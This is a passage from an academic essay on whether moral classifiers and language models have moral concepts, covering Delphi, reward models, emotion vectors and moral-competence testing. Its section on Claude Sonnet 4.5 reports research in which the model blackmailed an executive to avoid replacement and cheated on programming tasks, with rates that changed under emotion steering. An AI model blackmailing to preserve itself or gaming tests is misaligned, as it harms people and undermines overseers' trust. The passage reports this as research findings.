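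Delphi started as a language model already trained on a large body of text and on common-sense questions. The researchers then trained it on situations from the Norm Bank until its outputs came close to the workers' labels. If a user types in an act, Delphi outputs a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase, such as "it's rude". If a user types in a moral statement, it outputs whether society in general would agree.

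*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched people's judgements on 92.8% of examples outside its training data, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, two general language models that were given no sample answers. Delphi's accuracy was about 80% when it also had to separate good acts from merely optional ones. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show that Delphi knew more about morality, since only Delphi had trained on these workers' answers.

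Delphi handles context quite well. It outputs "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. The researchers wrote 259 situations in which extra details change how bad an act seems. Delphi's output always moved in the same direction as people's judgements, though not always by the same amount.

Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. It classed playing the drums at 12:15 p.m. as okay but at 12:30 p.m. as rude. It classed torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel, but torturing it "if others don't see it" as okay. It classed genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Hardly anyone approves of genocide that creates jobs, so these are bad predictions as well as bad moral judgements. They show that Delphi was an imperfect predictor, not that it was doing something other than predicting.

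Other errors probably came from the people who supplied the data. Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India was "it's normal", although many people there consider it unclean. The researchers tested Delphi on statements pairing 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of these statements overall, but with 6.1% of those about groups such as the poor and the homeless. A model that perfectly predicted the moral verdicts of prejudiced people would also make mistakes of this kind.

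Developers still use the same principle in *reward models*, which score text by how much people would approve of it. People compare two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the predicted probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B. It is σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods ultimately depend on labels from people, or from other models that simulate people.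 But according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a reward model also inherits values from the language model its developers built it on.

### McDowell's outsider

An argument McDowell gave in 1981 seems to imply that a system like Delphi could not work. He imagined an outsider studying a community with its own conception of some virtue. The outsider can see which actions people there apply the virtue's name to. McDowell doubted that the outsider could predict how they would use the word in new cases without at least trying to make sense of their admiration for those actions.

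His reason was that the actions may have nothing in common that can be stated in neutral terms. You can be cruel, for example, by pulling away a chair, reading a letter aloud or saying nothing, and each of these can be harmless on another occasion. A cruel act always differs in some further way from one that isn't cruel. But if you knew only the movements and sounds involved, the cruel acts might not look like a group, so you wouldn't know how to continue even a long list of them. Philosophers call such a concept *shapeless* at the neutral level.

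Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, reads McDowell as arguing that only creatures with our emotional nature can follow our moral concepts. Koons replies that shapelessness does not show this, because *belief* is shapeless too and nobody needs a special emotion to apply it. Very different machines could perhaps have beliefs, and their internal states might have nothing in common except being beliefs. Shapelessness shows only that you need the concept *cruel* to pick out the cruel acts, not what you need to have that concept.

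This seems right as a reply to the argument. But in one of the passages Koons quotes, McDowell claims less than Koons attributes to him. McDowell sees no difficulty if an outsider does not share the community's admiration, as long as the outsider tries to understand it.

Koons also cites the thrill killer Robert Harris, who he says knew that what he did was wrong but didn't care. Like Leo, such people are an unclear test of whether moral concepts require emotions, because they have some emotions.

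Delphi looks like a cleaner test, because nobody designed it to feel anything or to make sense of anyone's admiration. Jiang and colleagues also report that it reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400.

A defender of McDowell could answer that Delphi still relies on the community's sensibility, because it copies labels from workers who decided which acts belong together. That is true, but it doesn't save the argument, because McDowell's outsider has labels too. He can see as many actions as he likes that the community has called cruel, and McDowell claimed that these examples might not help him classify new actions.

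The defender has a stronger argument in the descriptions Delphi is given. Its input is a phrase such as "helping a friend spread fake news", rather than a neutral record of movements and sounds. Whoever wrote that phrase had already picked out the friendship and the falsehood as worth mentioning. Identifying those details from a full record of events would be much harder. Newer models have had trouble with a milder version of this task. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) mixed the morally relevant features of a scenario with other details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them.

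Before training on the labels, Delphi had also trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The people who wrote that text shared many of the workers' concerns, which probably helps explain why so few examples were enough.

Delphi counts against the claim that nobody can apply moral words to new cases without human emotions. A system without those emotions can apparently do so in many cases if it can learn from how people who have them talk. This does not refute McDowell's weaker claim, which is about someone who has only neutral descriptions.

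It is less clear how far such a system could go where the community has not yet made up its mind. Jiang and colleagues mention that people in much of the world once considered it normal to smoke in enclosed spaces. A classifier trained on the verdicts of that time would presumably have output "it's okay". Some people came to disagree because they noticed what the smoke did to others in the room, and public opinion later followed. The classifier would have changed its output only after enough people had changed their verdicts.

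### Delphi and the conditions for *wrong*

Even if Delphi agreed with Nora about every act, it could lack her concept *wrong*, because having that concept depends on how a thinker reaches a verdict and what the verdict commits her to.

The sentimentalist condition requires a thinker to be inclined to judge an act wrong when she is angry or feels guilty about it. Delphi fails this condition because nothing in its design corresponds to anger or guilt. Some newer models have internal states that play some of the causal roles of emotions, so it is harder to say whether they fail it too.

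Frank, who treats his own disgust as evidence that something is disgusting, comes closer than Delphi to meeting the corresponding condition for *disgusting*. He feels disgust when he smells the milk, and he could come to possess the concept fully if he stopped inferring and took that reaction at face value. Delphi starts from other people's reactions, and if its designers removed the prediction, it would have no reaction of its own to rely on.

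The practical condition requires that judging an act wrong commits a thinker to planning not to do it. Delphi makes no plans by itself, but other researchers have used it to steer a program away from harmful actions in a text-based game. One could argue that the combined system meets the condition, because it avoids whatever Delphi labels as wrong.

But an engineer could reverse this connection by changing one sign in the code. The program would then seek out the acts that Delphi labels as wrong, though the labels themselves would not change. The reversed program would be dangerous, but it is hard to see how it would be irrational by its own standards, in the way Tom is when he signs a contract against his own judgement. The original program avoids harmful acts because somebody connected the labels to its choices in that way. Similarly, a developer could just as easily train a chatbot to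 get low scores from a reward model as high ones.

The rationalist condition requires a thinker to find it compelling that certain basic kinds of act are wrong unless something justifies them. Delphi's outputs about the bear fit this pattern. In them, killing the bear is wrong, but saving a child justifies it and pleasing a child does not. The output about genocide and jobs doesn't fit, because nobody who understood what was wrong with genocide would count new jobs as a justification.

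The researchers later built a version that combines Delphi with ten moral principles, such as "do not kill". The program breaks a situation into parts, gets a verdict on each part from Delphi and from the principles, and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts. This version did 3.7% better on situations designed to make Delphi err and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

Such a system applies principles, but it has them only because the researchers put them in. That alone doesn't seem to disqualify it, since Nora's parents taught her that promises matter. But she can now see for herself why they matter, and could explain to her parents why a particular promise didn't bind her. If the researchers had put in "do not whistle" by mistake, the program would have weighed it the same way as "do not kill".

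### A drug that dulls anger

Even if Delphi lacks Nora's concept, its word "wrong" might still express a different one. An invented example shows what that concept could be.

A reaction predictor estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would disapprove of an act, and it outputs "wrong" whenever the estimate is above 0.5. Tom sold the diaries he had promised to burn. The predictor's estimate for this act is 0.93, so it outputs "wrong". Suppose someone then puts a drug in the water supply that dulls everybody's anger. People still understand what Tom did, but most no longer disapprove. When the engineers collect new answers and retrain the system, its estimate falls to 0.10 and its output changes to "not wrong".

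Whether the new output is a mistake depends on what the word means.

| What "wrong" means | Estimate of 0.93, before the drug | Estimate of 0.10, after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| People would disapprove | Tom's act is wrong | It is no longer wrong, so the new output is correct |
| People as they now are (before the drug) would disapprove | It is wrong | It is still wrong, and the new answers are irrelevant |
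| Disapproval is merited | It is wrong, if people were judging well | It is still wrong, because nothing about the act has changed |
| Whatever other people mean by "wrong" | It is wrong, if they are right about the act | It is still wrong if they still mean what they used to mean, so the system has taken over their mistake |

If "wrong" means that people would disapprove, then a drug that stopped people from disapproving would make it acceptable to break a promise to a dying friend. Nora would find this absurd, since she doesn't think that being outnumbered makes her wrong about Tom. The system's concept would therefore differ from hers and pick out a different property.

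Tying *wrong* to people's present reactions avoids the absurd result. Philosophers do the same with colour words, so that grass would still count as green if everyone's colour sensations were swapped. But this works less well for *wrong*. A system built this way in 1950 would always judge by the reactions of people in 1950, including their reactions to smoking in a crowded room. People who later changed their minds about smoking thought they had corrected a mistake, but by the system's standard their reactions had only changed and no longer counted.

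If "wrong" means that disapproval is merited, the fall to 0.10 is evidence, which may be good or bad. Suppose there had been no drug, but someone had found a letter in which Iris asks Tom to publish the diaries after all. The estimate might also have fallen from 0.93 to 0.10, but this time people would have changed their verdict for a good reason. A system that used only the numbers could not tell the two cases apart. One that grasped merit would have to treat them differently, because only the letter bears on whether Tom did anything wrong.

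If the system uses "wrong" deferentially, it is in the position of Burge's patient with an unreliable doctor. Its word means what other people's does, and it is mistaken about Tom because they are. If the drug wore off, people would correct themselves and the system would adopt their corrections. If the drug lasted for generations, the word might slowly come to mean something else, just as "arthritis" means something else in Burge's imaginary community.

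We can't tell from Delphi's accuracy which of these its word means, because all its labels came from people who hadn't taken any such drug, and for them the four candidates usually give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues want people to read Delphi's outputs as claims like "people think abandoning babies is bad" rather than "abandoning babies is bad". They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions without endorsing them.

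The designers' intentions do not settle what a system's words mean, but there seems to be little evidence that Delphi's words mean anything other than what its designers intended. The test about human rights may provide some. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi's rate of disagreement fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They conclude that it had learned to treat statements about the actual world and about an ideal world differently. They may be right, but people would also agree more readily that the poor should have a right than that they have it, so a good predictor of agreement would show the same difference.

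If we asked a newer language model whether Tom's act would still be wrong if everyone took the drug, it may well output "yes". Most people today would also answer yes, so a system that predicts their verdicts could pass this test as easily as a clever human mimic, while still meaning by "wrong" only that people would disapprove. A more revealing test would be to check the model's verdicts after people had really taken the drug and developers had trained it on their new answers.

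### Can a program defer?

The easiest way to credit a classifier with the concept *wrong* is through deference. Like Burge's patient, Delphi relies on other people, who can correct it. The researchers chose about 78,000 queries from the public, asked workers to fix any bad answers, and trained a new version on the results. The rate of disagreement with human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

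But retraining is quite unlike the patient's acceptance of correction. A thinker who defers to others needs at least some idea of whom to trust and about what. The patient sees why his belief about his thigh was wrong, and he would have kept it if he had thought the doctor was joking. The researchers could have trained Delphi on reversed labels, so that it classified helping a friend as bad, and the training would have worked just as well.

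Koons imagines Martians whose emotions are unlike ours and who have a moral concept that we can't follow. Now and then a human does something that falls under this concept, and all the Martians nearby run away screaming and kill themselves. These actions seem to us to have nothing in common. Koons thinks that we should obviously listen if a Martian warns us that we are about to do such a thing, but he accepts that we would be relying on the Martians' judgement without having their concept.

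We could still think "that is one of the things the Martians warn us about", and we would know why it mattered. We can tell a serious warning from a joke, and we would be suspicious of a Martian who wanted us out of the way. We would therefore be better placed than Delphi to defer, but even so, it is doubtful whether we would have even part of the concept.

The case that large language models use moral words deferentially is better than the case that Delphi does. They can define "wrong", distinguish what is wrong from what people merely condemn, and give reasons to prefer one authority to another. Burge's patient also has many true beliefs about arthritis, and without them we would hardly say that he was thinking about arthritis. If these outputs reflect something like beliefs, a language model may use *wrong* deferentially, much as he uses *arthritis*.

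Deferring to others could give the classifier only a partial grasp of moral concepts, and only as long as somebody else has a full one. This dependence matters more when developers replace human labels with labels from other models. If one model takes its verdicts from a second, and the second from a third, the chain still has to end with someone who judges acts without predicting what others will say about them.

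### Moral performance and moral competence

The other way to credit a system with the concept is to argue that it grasps merit for itself. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with several colleagues, set out a plan for testing something close to this. They define *moral performance* as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* as the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. The obstacle is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding, which they call the *facsimile problem*.

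Delphi's 92.8% measures performance, as do most of the scores that researchers have published since. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' ethical abilities. They found that the evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. A system that perfectly predicted human reactions would get full marks on such a test, whatever "wrong" meant in its answers.

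The roadmap recommends new questions that a model can't have met in its training data, with details that researchers can vary one at a time, including some that should matter to the answer and some that shouldn't. Joshua May, a co-author, gave the UAB Reporter (2026) an example: it is usually wrong to lie to your spouse, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Researchers should also vary the format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. May says a system that makes predictions without responding to the relevant reasons is not competent. He doesn't think current systems are competent, but allows that future ones might be.

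Delphi would do badly on these tests, as the example of the drums at 12:30 shows. Newer models do much better on some related tests. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes the most optimistic case. Zhu and Lazar used dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had marked models' discussions of the dilemmas against these checklists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar thought this unfair because no single answer mentions everything relevant, so they asked the models to write checklists too.

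The checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' checklists, whereas the models' ordinary answers had covered about 70%. The models also listed many considerations the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify morally relevant facts and turn them into moral considerations, and that they are significantly better at moral reasoning than people had believed.

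This is good evidence that the models know what bears on a moral question, which is a large part of what Nora draws on when she explains why Tom acted wrongly. But in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points in its checklists, a higher share than one of the three leading models did, and only 54% in its ordinary answers. If a small model can list the considerations this well but use them much less well, listing them probably takes less understanding than it seems to. A model could do it by predicting what a philosopher would write. Zhu and Lazar also treat making the list and organising a good answer as different abilities.

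A sceptic can repeat this objection for any test, saying that the model only predicted what a thoughtful person would say, but at some point the objection loses its force. To predict what a thoughtful person would conclude about a case that nobody has considered, a model has to work out which facts that person would count as reasons and how much weight they would give each. If it did this reliably, we would have about as much evidence that it grasped the reasons as we have for many people.

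We could still ask what its verdicts depend on. Suppose developers trained such a system on the answers of people who had taken the drug, and it still classed Tom's act as wrong because the new answers contained no new fact about the promise. Suppose it also changed its verdict when it received Iris's letter, even though most people hadn't heard about the letter and still condemned him. Its word "wrong" could then hardly mean that people would disapprove. Its concept would be at least as close to Nora's as *grum* is, the word used by the people who never get angry but who argue about promises and keep them.

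Those people make amends when they have done something grum and plan not to do it again, but the system might still do neither. A system could be morally competent in the roadmap's sense, and explain better than Nora why it was wrong to sell the diaries, even if its verdicts did not affect what it did. Such a system would fail the practical condition.

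## Models with sensory inputs and emotion-like states

Delphi relied only on what people had written. Other models also take in images, and some have internal states that influence their outputs somewhat as emotions influence people. Such a model might base a verdict on its own state, as Nora does when she looks at a tomato or smells old milk, instead of estimating how people would react.

### Thinkers without senses

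Critics of language models often argue that nothing can think unless it can sense, or once could, so a model trained only on text can't think. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, denies that thinking requires sensing. He describes a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses, bodily sensations or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. We seem able to conceive of such a being, and Chalmers takes this as a good reason to think it possible unless we find something that rules it out.

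*Strong concept empiricism* is the view that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience or sensory representations. If it is true, a being without senses would have no concepts to think with. *Weak concept empiricism* limits this claim to some concepts. Jesse Prinz, who ties *wrong* to anger and guilt, has defended the strong view about human beings. Chalmers thinks the psychological evidence favours the weak view, since experience is plausibly part of the concept *red* but hardly part of the concept *two*. He adds that evidence about people does little to show that every possible thinker is like us.

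Peacocke's account fits the weak view, because his condition for *red* mentions experience and his condition for "and" does not. Chalmers comes close to Peacocke's verdict on Mary. He thinks a pure thinker could have the concepts *I*, *cause* and *truth*, but could grasp *red* only as Mary does in her room, through mathematical structure or by deferring to other people. If the thinker exchanged text with people, it could, for example, pick up the name "Obama" and so think about Obama, much as we think about people we have only read about, but it still would not fully grasp *red*.

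Chalmers does not discuss whether a pure thinker could have moral concepts, and the answer depends on which condition for having the concept *wrong* is correct. Under the sentimentalist condition, a pure thinker would be in the same position with *wrong* as with *red*. It might meet the practical condition, since Chalmers thinks it could grasp concepts tied to mental action, such as deciding. Under the rationalist condition, it would only partly understand the principle that causing pain for no reason is wrong, because Chalmers counts *painful* among the concepts a pure thinker could not fully possess. It might do better with the principle about promises.

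### A camera pointed at a tomato

Suppose engineers connect a language model to a camera and point the camera at Nora's tomato. The model outputs "that one is red". The image changes the model's internal activity, which directly produces the output, without relying on any belief about how tomatoes look to people. Chalmers does not argue that language models really think, but we can assume that this one does and ask whether it meets the perceptual clause in Peacocke's condition for *red*.

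The clause first requires an experience that lets the thinker pick out an object as "that one". Whether or not the model has experiences, its camera lets it track the tomato as someone moves it around the table, and point a robot arm at it.

The thinker must also take the viewing conditions to be normal. If the engineers tell the model that they have put a red filter over the lens, it should stop calling things red on the basis of the image. A simple program that outputs "red" whenever enough pixels have certain values would keep doing so. It would also fail the general clause, because it would output nothing about the tomato once Nora had shut it in a box.

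The thinker must also judge the tomato red *because* of how the experience presents it. The man with the pocket colour meter failed this condition because he ignored how things looked to him, but the camera model has no other way of seeing to ignore. Unlike Mary, it also doesn't infer the colour from a reading.

The fact that the model learned the word "red" from captions people wrote does not show that it is only predicting captions, since Nora also learned the word from other people, the adults who called things red. The difference would show in how the model responded now to news that most people had started to call ripe tomatoes green. A caption predictor would switch to "green". A model that judged by its own camera could conclude that people had changed the meaning of the word, or that something had happened to their eyes.

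The remaining requirement is that the tomato appear in a red′ region. Whether the camera model meets it depends on how we understand red′, the property that goes with the experience red things normally produce. On an *experiential reading*, a region is red′ only if somebody consciously experiences it. The camera model then meets the requirement only if it is conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that.

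On a *role reading*, a region is red′ if it is in the state that red things normally produce in the thinker, and that state plays the right role. The state must mark where the thing is in the scene, and it must be more like the state that orange things produce than the one that blue things produce. The thinker must also be able to compare it with other such states and rely on it in making judgements. These conditions don't require the thinker to have the concept *red*, so the reading is not circular. A model with camera input could meet them without being conscious.

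Peacocke was writing about conscious experience, so the experiential reading is surely closer to what he meant. Whether the clause requires experience depends on why experience matters to having the concept. On his later account, experience supplies a sample with which Nora compares other things, but a stored camera state could serve as a sample too. If experience matters because it gives Nora a reason for her judgement, the model also does fairly well. It could report that the tomato is darker near the stalk and a little more orange than the strawberry beside it, whereas the blindseer just finds herself with a belief. But if Campbell is right that only conscious attention lets us know which property we are thinking about, the model is in the same position as the blindseer, despite its more detailed information.

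Now suppose the blindseer's unconscious states let her compare shades as finely as Nora does. On the role reading, she then fully possesses the concept *red*. Yet if she gained conscious sight, it seems she could look at a tomato and learn something from the thought that *this* is red. That is some evidence for the experiential reading, since Lonely Mary's surprise was our reason for thinking that her concept Q was not ours. A defender of the role reading has to say that the blindseer would only be getting used to a new way of receiving the same information.

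The role reading may also admit too many systems. Chalmers points out that a model receives both images and text as sequences of numbers. Engineers could therefore write out the camera's whole image as text and give it to a model without a camera, which might handle it just as well if it were powerful enough. If the first model sees the tomato, it is hard to explain why the second does not. Chalmers considers three answers: that neither model has sensory representations, that both do, or that only the first does because images play a different role in it from text. He leaves the question open but leans towards saying both do.

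Mary could read the same printout and work out that there is something red in the top left corner, but she would clearly be inferring it. In a model, there may be no clear line between seeing and inferring. The pattern of similarities among colours does not separate the two. Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and others suggesting that models trained only on text arrange colours in nearly the same structure as models also trained on images. So a text-only model may already place orange between red and yellow.

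### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The affective input condition for *disgusting* links feeling disgust at a thing to judging it disgusting, and it raises the same question about consciousness. But first we need to know whether models have states that work anything like disgust or anger.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-like states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, including "disgusted", "angry" and "guilty". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed these stories, in the form of lists of numbers. They averaged the lists for each emotion, subtracted the average for all the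 emotions, and removed patterns that also occur in emotionally neutral text. The result was an *emotion vector*, the pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the message was just as cheerful. The "angry" vector became active when a user wanted to get young, poorer players to spend more on a game with gambling features.

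The researchers tested whether the vectors affect what the model does by *steering* it, which means adding a vector to its internal activations or subtracting one from them. They first had the model choose between two activities at a time, and used the choices to rate each activity the way chess players are rated. The ratings ran from about 520 for a plan to kill large numbers of people to nearly 2,900 for openly admitting uncertainty. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read the description of an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

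In another test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" instead raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. The results were similar for programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model cheated on about 5% of these when the researchers steered it strongly away from desperation, and on about 70% when they steered it strongly towards desperation.

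Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects do not depend only on whether a mood is good or bad. Some effects are also specific in a way that would make sense in a person. With a lot of added anger, the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage.

Two of the results are closer to moral judgement. When the researchers subtracted the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations, and in one run it called the blackmail "ethically justified". They also asked it to describe what it is like to help someone defraud elderly people of their savings. It refused both normally and with a little of the "blissful" vector added. With a moderate amount, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". With more still, it wrote about spreading happiness instead of the fraud.

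The researchers report that at the moderate strength, the model still understood what the activity was. So its evaluation changed while its grasp of the facts apparently did not, which is roughly what one would expect from an affective input condition. But calling something delightful is different from judging it permissible, and the vector may simply make cheerful words more likely.

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. A vector mostly tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they found no lasting mood, although the model can recover the emotion from earlier text. The same vectors become active when a user or someone in a story has the emotion, so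 they are not specific to the model's own character.

This last finding makes it less clear whose emotion the vectors represent. The clerk in the food laboratory could think about disgust without ever having felt it. If the "disgusted" vector is active whenever anyone in a text is disgusted, it may only represent the concept *disgust*. A model that used this vector to judge something disgusting would then be more like the clerk than like Nora.

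There is evidence that the vectors do more than this. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat, even when nothing it wrote sounded desperate, whereas thinking about desperation does not usually make people cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues explain this by saying that the model acts by playing a character, the assistant, so whatever it uses to represent a character's emotions also helps to determine what it does. A novelist can write a furious speech without being furious because she has a life apart from her characters, but it is much less clear that a language model has anything similar.

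### Whether the emotion has to be felt

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that we should judge whether a model has emotions by looking for two functions, not by asking whether it feels anything. They would not rule out emotions because a model lacked facial expressions, bodily arousal or even conscious feeling. One function of emotions is to interpret a situation in the light of a person's concerns, which is why the same event can frighten one person and excite another. The other is to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while and then fade. A group under threat can show the same changes, although it has no body of its own.

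They argue that Claude falls short of this standard. It does detect the emotional significance of a situation flexibly. But human fear produces brain activity that varies between people and occasions, and they think an unchanging fear vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word. They also find no sign that the vectors narrow the model's attention, speed up its decisions or change its motivation. In their view, the vectors affect the output the same way anything else in the text does.

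The argument from variability seems weak. Averaging 1,200 stories gives a single vector however much the stories differ, so having one vector for fear does not show that every instance of fear in the model is the same. The argument about reorganisation is stronger, though it is odd to say that a state which more than triples the rate of blackmail leaves motivation unchanged. Sofroniew and colleagues answer the point about duration by noting that brains need persistent activity to stay in a state, whereas a language model can consult the earlier text at every step, so we should perhaps not expect its emotions to last in the same way.

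A state could fail this test for being an emotion and still meet the input condition. For *disgusting*, the condition requires a state that sour milk and blocked drains produce, that is directed at them, and that makes a certain judgement compelling. The state doesn't obviously have to speed up decisions.

If Goldenberg and Gross are right that emotions need not be conscious, we can read "when she feels disgust at something" in the input condition as "when she is disgusted by something". This role reading is easier to accept than the one for red′, because the clerk could probably recognise disgust from knowing what it does, whereas Marianna couldn't recognise red that way.

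Some of what disgust does is hard to specify, though. A vector that merely made the word "disgusting" more likely would be like Johnston's urge to turn doorknobs, which presented nothing as good. A functional emotion would be enough only if it bore on the judgement as Nora's disgust does, by drawing the model's attention to something about the milk and leading it to take the verdict back on learning that the smell came from somebody's shoes. Nobody has shown that the vectors in Claude do this for *disgusting*. If they did, it would be hard to say what the model still lacked without insisting that disgust must be conscious.

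### What models associate with abstract words

If emotion-like states contributed to a model's concepts, one might expect emotions to appear among the associations it lists for a word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models a task that psychologists had given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, the model listed four properties, situations or associations. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another model, whose accuracy the researchers had checked, sorted the answers into four kinds: perception and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and mere word associations.

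The researchers then calculated how closely each model's mix of answers followed the human mix from word to word. The best model's correlation with people was only about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

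The original study used German words and the models received English translations, which may have lowered the correlations. But the result was similar in a second experiment based on a different study, where the best models reached 0.33 and people 0.91.

The models did much better when the researchers asked about emotion directly, by having them rate how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to things like colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Developers have since released newer models, which may score higher, particularly on the ratings.

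Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the emotional side of a word's meaning when asked, but do not draw on it as people do when they answer freely. Zhu and Lazar found a similar gap for moral considerations with their checklists.

This fits the idea that models know about emotions mainly as the clerk does, but it does not show that they lack the concepts. A judge who hears the word "justice" and thinks of courts, statutes and appeals understands it as well as someone who thinks of anger at a bully. The task measures what comes to mind, and as Fodor pointed out about *dog*, much of what comes to mind with a concept may not be part of it.

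Moral dumbfounding gives more direct evidence about moral verdicts. It occurs when people condemn a harmless but taboo act without being able to say why, as readers of Haidt's incest story did. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced, condemned such acts nearly as much as people do. The models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how much it would bother someone, not on how much harm they thought it did.

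People also show this link between what bothers them and what they think wrong, but in a model it is much weaker evidence of a gut reaction. People have written a great deal about both, so a system that predicted their answers would reproduce the link without having any reaction of its own.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 could act as well as answer questions. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped users who asked for help in carrying them out, though it always refused when a user openly stated a malicious purpose. Helping with an act is different from doing it, and Nora might drive a friend to an appointment she disapproves of. So these results don't establish that GPT-5 fails the practical condition, which requires that calling an act wrong commit one to avoiding it. But we would expect just this combination of condemning and helping if "wrong" in its answers meant only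 that people would be bothered.

### Changing the state but not the prediction

A model's moral verdicts could correlate with its emotion-like states because the states cause the verdicts, or because its predictions about people produce both. To find out which, researchers would have to change the states and see what else changes.

Suppose a man promises to burn a dead friend's diary unread, but reads it first. Researchers ask a model to rate how wrong this was from 1 to 7 and to estimate what share of people would condemn it. It answers 4 and 50%. They then strengthen its "angry" vector and ask both questions again. The numbers in this table are invented.

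| New verdict | New prediction | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | The state affects the verdict without going through the prediction |
| 6 | 80% | The verdict follows the prediction, or the state affects both separately |
| 4 | 80% | The state affects estimates of other people but not the verdict |
| 4 | 50% | The state does not affect either answer |

Only the first result would clearly support an affective input condition, because a reaction predictor's verdict can't change while its prediction stays the same. The second would not be clear evidence against the condition, since an angry person may also overestimate how many people share her anger.

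The first result could still mislead if the prediction stayed at 50% only because the model had memorised a survey. So the cases should be new, and researchers should check that they can change the prediction in other ways, for instance by telling the model that a drug has dulled everybody's anger. If the predicted share then fell to 10% while the verdict stayed at 4, they would have shown that the verdict and the prediction can each change without the other.

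No one seems to have published this test in full, but several studies cover parts of it. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotion words to short descriptions of everyday acts. One description begins "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and a second version of it replaces "joy" with "remorse". Adding a positive emotion generally raised models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and adding a negative one lowered them, by up to about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Larger models' ratings changed less, and people's ratings showed no such systematic shift.

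But the emotion belongs to the person in the story, not to whoever is judging the act, so a model could treat it as information about the act. This may explain why remorse was an exception and made acts seem *more* acceptable, since we often think better of people who are sorry.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer. In its experiments, researchers steered models towards disgust and had them judge stories about harm, unfairness and impurity. Disgust reliably made the models' condemnation stronger, though they still condemned the more harmful acts more strongly. The hypnosis experiment on people had a similar result. To rule out the possibility that the models were only predicting how people react, researchers would also have to ask the steered models what other people would say.

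Steering can also change moral answers without involving any emotion. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding vectors for moral concepts shifted the answers 14 models gave to a moral questionnaire. If a "disgusted" vector overlapped with a vector for moral impurity, adding it might change the model's verdict directly rather than through an emotion-like state.

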